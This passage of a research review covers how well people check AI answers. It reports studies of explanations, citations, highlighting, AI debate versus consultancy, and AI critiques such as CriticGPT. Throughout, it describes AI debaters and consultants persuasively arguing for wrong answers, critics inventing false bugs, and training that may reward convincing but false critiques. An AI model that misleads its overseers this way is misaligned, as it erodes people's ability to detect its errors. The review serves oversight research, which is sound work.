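| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, so *d′* was negative. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The wrong answers probably sounded more plausible than the right ones.

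Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so a general change in willingness to accept answers can't fully explain the improvement. Links raised *d′*, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, by about 0.5, which is roughly three times the standard error if all judgements are independent. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%.

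People accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers even when the answers came with links alone. One reason is that they opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence opened in the same window, nearly everyone looked at it.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

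The links were also unusually helpful. The researchers took them from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant, and that the pages tended to be accurate. Wrong answers therefore often came with links to pages that contradicted them, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer for this reason. Links to pages that repeated the error would presumably have made people more likely to accept the wrong answer.

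#### Explanations that contradict themselves

Some of Theta's explanations contained evidence against its answers. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million, roughly half of the 430 million or so it gave for South America. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did.

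Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This fits Si and colleagues' finding that readers often catch wrong explanations through contradictions. But every answer with a contradictory explanation in this experiment was wrong, and people still accepted most of them. Kim and colleagues didn't control which explanations contained contradictions, so the three questions involved may also have differed in other ways.

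### Trust in citations that don't support the answer

A citation can affect a reader who never opens it, because its presence suggests that someone could check the answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Some answers had reference links, and the researchers randomly varied whether those links were valid or were broken, invalid or made up.

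Links increased people's trust in an answer and their willingness to share it. Invalid links had as much effect as valid ones, even though people given links clicked more and spent longer on the results. Trust was measured as an average of ratings for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) got a slightly different result in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In their study, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations from a web search for the chatbot's answer, while others got citations chosen at random from those for other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

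Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but did so for only 9.8% of answers with citations. When they checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the benefit of an irrelevant citation, but people may also have been more likely to check answers they already doubted. People in this experiment trusted random citations less than relevant ones, while Li and Aral found no difference between valid and invalid links. This might be because an address from an unrelated site is easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas an invented one can look right.

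Neither experiment measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. In Li and Aral's, the answer was the same whether its links worked or not, so trusting an answer with a broken link wasn't necessarily a mistake. The results do suggest that citations make people who don't read them more willing to accept an answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this effect may have worked against the benefit of reading the sources. Some participants wrote that links made an answer seem more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that lacked links. Yet Theta's answers were right equally often with and without links, so people couldn't use the presence of links to judge which answers to accept.

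### Highlighting facts from the question

An AI can also refer back to the question, which is useful when the answer isn't in any document. In a technique called highlighted chain of thought, the model repeats the question with its key facts marked, then marks where its reasoning uses them. Matching colours let the reader trace each number or name back to the question. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps people check arithmetic and reading-comprehension answers.

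Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Some saw highlighted answers, and others saw answers from the same set without the highlighting. Half of the answers available to each group were right.

| | Average time | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 78.8% | 27.8% | 1.39 |
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84.5% | 45.2% | 1.14 |

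Students decided about 25% faster with highlights, but they were more likely to accept answers, especially wrong ones. If the two groups were about equal in size, the rise in false acceptances is about two and a half times its standard error, while the rise in correct acceptances is small enough to be due to chance.

At these rates, highlights would raise checking accuracy if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time, which is close to the break-even points for explanations compared with source passages. If the AI were right 90% of the time, students would judge about 82% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. Nguyen and colleagues estimate from a similar calculation that highlights would improve checking by about three percentage points on average across the benchmarks they used, because the models answer most of the questions correctly.

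The scoring may exaggerate the difference between the groups, because the researchers counted running out of time as judging the answer wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would make them seem better at catching wrong answers and worse at accepting right ones than they were.

The wrong answers that students accepted suggest how highlights can mislead. One passage described an American football game in which a kicker made field goals of 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter, then ended the game with another of 37 yards. The AI was asked how many field goals he kicked in that quarter and answered two instead of three. It had not highlighted the 37-yard kick, so a student who checked only the highlighted text would have found support for the answer and missed the third field goal.

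## Human judges of AI debates

In the football example, a second AI arguing for three field goals could have quoted the 37-yard kick, and the reader would only have had to check that the quote was in the passage. Debate applies this idea to hard questions in general.

### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the usual version, two AIs defend opposing answers. Both write an opening argument, then respond to each other for several rounds. A judge reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer. Since each AI's goal is to win, it should point out any false claim its opponent makes.

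The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and a judge can trust the winning answer without being able to solve the problem.

A sum shows how this could work for a problem too long for the judge to check. Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers. The AI with the wrong total has to give a subtotal for each half of the list. The two subtotals must add up to the wrong total, so at least one of them is wrong. Its opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal and asks for the subtotals of its two halves. After ten steps only one number is left, and the judge can compare the AI's value for it with the list. The judge has done ten short additions instead of adding up 1,024 numbers.

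Irving and colleagues made the general argument by analogy with complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. As Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) summarise it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a judge who can do only quick calculations could correctly answer any question in a class called PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. PSPACE includes problems that seem far too hard for such a judge to solve alone.

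The main theoretical objection is that the honest AI may not be able to find the error. In the example, it can find the error by adding up each half. But a long scientific argument might have hundreds of plausible steps, and an AI could have good reason to think the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. The judge would then have to weigh a detailed case against a vague objection. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

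Newer protocols are meant to make the honest AI's job easier. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, one AI breaks its claim into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the protocol's aim as reducing the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. The protocol's mathematical guarantee depends on further assumptions, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

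Debate helps only if the judge recognises a lie once the opponent has exposed it. Irving and colleagues wrote that finding out whether debate works with human judges would take significant research.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In the earliest experiments, published in two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, first for one turn and then for two. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither version significantly improved judges' accuracy.

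Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, allowed longer debates and hid the text from the judge completely. The questions were about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Most people had got each question wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone had got it right with unlimited time. The judge saw the question, what the debaters wrote, and two answers, one right and the other the most tempting wrong one. Few people could have known the answers beforehand, and judges began close to 50% confident in nearly every session.

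The debaters in the main experiment were people, standing in for future AIs that argue well. The 19 participants, who acted as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Software highlighted exact quotes so the judge could tell them apart from the debater's own claims. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

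The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one person, the consultant, argued for an assigned answer and the judge could ask questions. The assigned answer was right half the time, and the consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story. The *p*-value was calculated as if every session were independent, although the same 19 people took part repeatedly. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy four months after they started collecting debates, so the two groups differ in more than format.

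Consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. In debates, 46% of mistakes happened because the debater with the right answer had overlooked an important argument or passage, and 33% because the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides.

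Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in both roles. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 kept repeating quotes it had already used, and as a consultant it was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% when it argued for the right answer.

#### Stronger AI debaters

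In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of stories and questions but got better arguments from the AI. Their debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. This selection did not use the correct answers, so it favoured persuasive arguments on both sides.

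The human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions well, so the 88% comes from careful, practised readers.

They also studied how stronger selection for persuasiveness affected accuracy, using AI models as judges. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. In a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters, arguing for the right answer was an advantage, especially for the more persuasive versions. A plausible reason is that the story contains more good evidence for the right answer, which a skilled debater can find, while a skilled consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no opponent to point out what it leaves out.

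This suggests that debate could improve as AIs become more persuasive. But Khan and colleagues did not test whether the trend holds for human judges, who may fall for different tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that techniques such as jargon and padding moved 369 people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

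#### What the hidden text contributes

A debate can give the judge new evidence when the judge cannot see the story, but it has to help in some other way when the judge can see the whole problem.

The verified quotes are just as important, because they give the judge something to check. If a debater could invent a passage, the opponent could only deny that it existed, and the judge would have to guess which of them was lying. With verified quotes, the judge knows the words are in the story. A real quote can still mislead, as some of GopherCite's did, but an opponent can supply the context it leaves out.

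However, the judges in these experiments could have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them. People who could read the stories answered at least 89% of the questions correctly, so debate came close to the accuracy of reading the source but did not exceed it. A debate of 900 words or less is much quicker to read than a story of about 5,000 words, which would help someone facing thousands of pages of documents. But this benefit may come mostly from finding the relevant passages, which an AI can also do without a debate, as with Jain and colleagues' selected quotes.

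### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have views, whereas hardly anyone has a view on an obscure science fiction story. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

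Judges first said whether they thought a claim was true. They then read arguments from GPT-4o over three rounds, during which they could ask questions. GPT-4o had relevant sources to cite. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a verdict that was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
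|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. They write in their abstract that debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, by 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures are the gaps between debate and consultancy at the end. The gap is wider for people with mainstream beliefs because consultancy made them less accurate.

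When these people started with the right verdict and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right verdict only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, the judge switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Much of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore came from people giving up fewer correct answers.

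Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

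### When the AI is usually right

In a consultancy, the AI is right only half the time, so participants gain nothing by trusting it. Chatbot users usually have a more accurate AI, and they know it. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of this second situation. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and the researchers told people that it was right most of the time but not always.

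In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with the AI and then revised their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI (*p* = 0.007). Those who had first read the AI's arguments for both answers scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

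The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without. After about 16 hours of research each, people were no more accurate than if they had simply copied the AI, and they had become more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

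This seems to conflict with *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI did substantially better than either the people or the AI alone. The reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests that part of this improvement may have come from some participants answering on their own when they knew the answer and copying the AI when they didn't. On factual questions, people who sent the AI more than one message were less likely to answer correctly than those who sent one or none.

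This strategy can work well without checking the AI's answers. If a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and copies an AI that is right on 60% of the rest, they will score 72%. But the benefit shrinks as AIs learn more of what people know, and it disappears when the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't. The reanalysis is exploratory, and people may have sent more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

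### Debates with no hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, which involved 507 people and used no hidden text or verified quotes. Judges had to decide between two statements about a scientific or technical development, such as quantum computers or images of black holes, without looking anything up. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

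In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had restricted the market for supersonic passenger flights by banning them in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and then concluded that they weren't viable. The researchers also required each debater to defend a broader position, so the AI with the false statement had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent could respond by citing Concorde. That should have made the false side unusually hard to defend, although a judge who had never heard of Concorde couldn't verify that it existed.

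Before each session, judges said which of the two broader positions they believed. Carro and colleagues wanted about half to start out believing the wrong one, and randomly removed responses from the larger group when the numbers were too uneven. The accuracy figures therefore describe a balanced sample rather than the public.

The table compares the 92 people who judged a debate on their own with the 80 in the consultancy condition. The third and fourth rows are calculated from the published percentages.

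| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed to the right answer, of those wrong at first | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Changed to the wrong answer, of those right at first | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The gain with debate was significant (*p* = 0.028) and the small fall with consultancy was not, but this does not establish that the two formats differ. Carro and colleagues compared each of these two groups with its own starting point. The direct comparison they report in their human results is between two versions of debate.

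The evidence for a difference in final accuracy seems weak. The gap between 57.6% and 48.8% is about 9 points, with a roughly calculated standard error of nearly 8. The groups also differed in other ways. More judges held the right broad belief in the consultancy group (60%) than in the debate group (51%), and this difference should have favoured consultancy. The consultancy judges also earned less, about £11 an hour compared with £17.

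The changes of mind are more informative. People who started with the wrong answer corrected it about as often after debate as after consultancy, but those who started with the right answer abandoned it four times as often after consultancy, a difference of more than three standard errors. This comparison was not planned in advance, but its result matches the one for the COVID-19 claims. In both experiments, debate helped mainly by preventing a persuasive AI from misleading people.

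#### How large was the gain?

The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate, because the judges in that group started at 41%, below the 50% or so expected from guessing between two options. Two other groups read debates in the same format before discussing them with other people or with AIs. Before any discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

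This larger sample gives a smaller estimate but stronger evidence that debate helped. The first group's final accuracy of 57.6% could have resulted from guessing, while 59% among 324 people is about three standard errors above 50%. Judges were still wrong about two times in five, and those who started with the wrong broad belief remained below 50% after the debate in all three groups.

#### Voting

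The highest figure that Carro and colleagues report for human judges is 65.3%, for weighted voting, in which more confident judges count for more. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated from their individual answers what each group would have decided.

Voting itself accounts for only a small part of these results. If each judge is right 59% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the result for simple voting. Weighting the votes added another 2.8 points, which is two groups out of 72. Discussion did not detectably improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards, though they became more confident.

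### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the AI has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A chatbot normally argues for the answer it considers most likely.

We can estimate how much this matters from Rahman and colleagues' results. Judges accepted about 84% of the right verdicts that a consultant argued for and 63% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would be right 79% of the time, well above the 70% they reached with debate. Judges would be equally accurate with either format if the AI were right about 70% of the time. For the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation gives about 86%.

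Like the earlier break-even points, these estimates assume that judges behave the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy and that both kinds of error are equally harmful. Debate would still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful, since judges of the COVID-19 debates chose the wrong verdict only 30% of the time. But an experiment in which debate beats consultancy doesn't show that debate also beats an ordinary explanation from a good AI.

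#### Against an AI that picks its own side, and against the source

Kenton and colleagues tested some of the missing comparisons in 2024, using AI models as judges. The questions came from nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic. The models were weak by current standards, so the results are mainly useful for showing how much the baseline matters.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate was also better than letting the judge answer alone, but not better than giving the judge the article. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

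They also let the AI choose which answer to defend. With a single consultant, judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. When the AI faced an opponent, judges followed its choice less often, doing slightly worse when it had chosen correctly and much better when it had not. Readers in Si and colleagues' study responded similarly to explanations that argued both sides of a factual claim.

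None of the human experiments described here made the full set of comparisons. Khan and colleagues compared judges who saw debates with unaided judges, but took their figure for people who could read the stories from an earlier study. Both Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy before and after the arguments, which shows a gain over unaided judgement, but neither team gave a group of judges the source material alone.

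#### Does the arguing matter?

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer and the debaters respond to each other. A two-sided explanation also presents a case for each answer but includes no exchange between debaters, so it would be useful to know how much of debate's advantage comes from that exchange.

Signal detection theory gives a rough answer. Suppose a judge reads two separate arguments, one for each answer, and picks the one that seems more convincing. If *d′* measures how well the judge can tell a right argument from a wrong one when hearing only one of them, then

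accuracy with both arguments = Φ(*d′* / √2),

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a rate, reversing z. The formula assumes that how convincing one argument seems doesn't affect how convincing the other seems.

In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, wrong arguments convinced the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that right arguments convinced the judge about 88% of the time. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.43, from which the formula predicts 84% accuracy for a judge who reads both arguments. Judges' actual accuracy with debate was also 84%. The table shows the same calculation for the other experiments. The published figures from Khan and colleagues and from Carro and colleagues don't separate right arguments from wrong ones, so those rows assume that judges had no general tendency to accept or reject what the consultant said.

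| Experiment | Consultancy | Predicted for two separate arguments | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 89% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 49% | 48% | 58% |

In three of the five comparisons, debate did about as well as the formula predicts for debaters who don't respond to each other. GPT-4's debates did worse than predicted. Carro and colleagues' did better, but with groups of 80 and 92, the gap from the prediction is only about one standard error. The formula is crude, partly because a consultant had more room to write than each debater and could answer the judge's questions. But these results give little reason to think the rebuttals helped much.

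A direct test would compare debate with two arguments that don't respond to each other, a format that Arnesen and colleagues call double consultancy. They used it with AI judges, and it was the strongest of their alternatives to debate. None of the human experiments in the table included it.

Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals in experiments with newer AI judges, which could see the whole problem. One AI solved a programming task or a visual logic puzzle, and a second AI, free to agree or disagree, assessed the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the second AI made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones: false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points, and false rejections hardly changed. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The second AI helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution and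 the judge checked its objections instead of treating them as one more opinion.

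## AI critiques and task breakdowns for human checkers

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a second AI helped when the judge tested its objections, or critiques. Two debaters critique each other, but an AI can also write critiques without defending its own answer.

Critiques might be easier to check than rationales because they point to a particular step. The checker can test that step alone, whereas confirming a rationale means testing every step, since one bad step can ruin the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A checker can add the 5 and the 9 in that column, see that nothing carries over from the column to its right, and reject the answer without looking at the other digits.

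This advantage is limited to finding errors. A critique that holds up proves the answer wrong, but refuting it leaves the answer's other steps unchecked. A critic's failure to find fault is reassuring only if it usually finds the faults that exist. Critiques also argue only against the answer. One-sided explanations often made people more likely to accept any answer, so critiques could make people more likely to reject any answer.

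### Planted flaws in summaries

The two best-known experiments on AI critiques come from OpenAI and used models that are now several generations old. In the earlier one, Saunders and colleagues asked people to find faults in summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. AI wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, in some cases deliberately including a flaw that would be hard to spot.

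Checkers reported as many faults as they could find. Half the time, they also saw up to eight critiques from the AI, which they could adopt with a click. The people who wrote the misleading summaries then judged whether checkers had found the planted flaw and whether the other faults they reported were real.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
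| Valid faults reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| AI-written summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of AI-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of planted flaws that people found rose by 18 points, about two and a half times the standard error. The share of reported faults that were valid hardly changed, but people reported more faults, so they also reported more invalid ones. Judging by the figures, invalid faults rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

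The experiment can't show whether critiques helped people tell good summaries from bad ones. Every misleading summary had a flaw, so nobody could wrongly reject one. The AI-written summaries were a more natural test, but no one verified the faults people reported in them. The AI offered critiques of every summary, including any flawless ones, and most of the additional faults people reported were minor. The lower ratings may therefore reflect real faults that people would have missed, or just a greater readiness to find fault. Saunders and colleagues first asked people to compare answers, which is closer to ordinary checking, but found that task harder to work with.

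### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI critiques of code that ChatGPT had written for realistic requests. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained on people's ratings of critiques. This training could also reward false critiques that people found convincing.

One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can confirm this by reading one line of code.

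The checkers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Some wrote their reviews from scratch, while others edited CriticGPT's critique. Other contractors then rated the reviews. They had a description of the known bug but didn't know who had written each review.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the help made no difference. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews of naturally occurring bugs than unaided contractors did. CriticGPT working alone also caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than unaided contractors did.

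CriticGPT also reported more trivial and invented bugs than people did. Contractors who started from its critique often deleted comments and less often added them. Their edited reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false complaints, though still more than the reviews of unaided contractors. So the contractors helped mainly by removing false complaints.

McAleese and colleagues could also adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each program, scored each critique on its predicted quality plus a bonus for every passage it criticised, and chose the one with the highest score. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which balance would help checkers most.

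In another test, they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this gap may exist because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. There was also no independent record of which answers were flawed, so some of the lower ratings may be mistakes. People still had to read the other 76% of reports, which did not lead to a large change in rating.

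### What false alarms cost

To see how false alarms affect a checker, suppose 10 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong. The checker accepts every answer that the critic passes and spends ten minutes on each one it flags. They confirm every real fault but also believe one in three false alarms. The table compares a critic that flags answers sparingly with one that flags them more readily.

| | Cautious critic | Eager critic |
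|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Right answers flagged, out of 90 | 18 | 45 |
| Time spent on flagged answers | 4 h 20 min | 9 h |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 15 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 92 | 84 |

The eager critic helps the checker catch one more error, but it adds almost five hours of work and leads them to reject nine more right answers. Accepting every answer unread would produce 90 correct decisions, which is more than this checker makes with the eager critic. Even ignoring the time, the eager critic is the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

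The harm from false alarms also depends on how often the AI is right. With the cautious critic, only 8 of the 26 flagged answers are wrong. If half of the AI's answers were wrong, the same critic would flag 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so 80% of its flags would be justified. A critic that works well on a weak AI can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a better one. Experiments in which every answer contains a flaw, like the main tests of both OpenAI critics, can't reveal this problem.

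Assuming that people believe a third of false alarms may be realistic, because even experts often miss errors in an AI's assessments. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, a *d′* of about 1.1. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Subtle false alarms may be similarly hard to dismiss, although rating a video is a different task from confirming a bug.

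### Critiques of critiques

Because critiques can be wrong, another option is to have the AI critique them too. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that each further level of critique should be easier for a person to judge, because the earlier levels have already identified the important steps.

They tested this with 32 graduates on two sets of exam questions, one in mathematics and one in English reading. AI models outperformed the graduates on both sets. At the first level, people saw two AI solutions to a question and chose an answer. At the next level, they also saw two AI critiques of those solutions, and at the last, they also saw two critiques of the critiques. The same model, either the smaller or the larger version of Qwen2.5, wrote the solutions and all the critiques. The table shows how often people chose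 the right answer, with averages calculated from the other rows.

| Questions and model | Two solutions | With critiques | With critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Average | 62.1% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

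People working unaided answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English ones correctly, so seeing the solutions helped a lot. Adding critiques raised average accuracy by only about two points. Each score seems to be based on 64 questions, with a standard error of about six points, so the gain from critiques could easily be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic because they compare people's accuracy with the AI's at the previous level. People with critiques were usually more accurate than the critiques, but people who saw only the two solutions were also more accurate than the solutions, by the same average margin of 5.3 points. The critiques may have added little because the model that wrote them had also written the solutions and could easily miss the same mistakes again.

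Wen and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 2 to 8 points on all five sets of questions when people wrote the solutions and the critiques. A majority vote among several first-level judgements did nearly as well on most sets, which suggests that much of the gain came from pooling several people's opinions.

### People who split the question themselves

A checker can also divide a question into parts and use the AI on each. Bowman and colleagues had participants chat with an unreliable AI and let them work out how to do this. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Another answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the whole story.

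| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People's average confidence, alone and with the AI | 54% → 80% | 38% → 75% |

On the exam questions, participants found it useful to ask for individual facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions, which exposed inconsistencies. They learned to trust the AI on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked for quotes, or searched the text for distinctive words from the AI's replies, such as "radium gun". These methods replace a judgement about the whole answer with smaller checks.

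But the experiment didn't compare people who used these methods with people who didn't, and each result comes from only four people. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group, who had scored 84% or 89% without the AI, because the study was meant to test people who needed help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, though their accuracy with the AI barely improved between the first and second halves. They could be badly overconfident. When the group's combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

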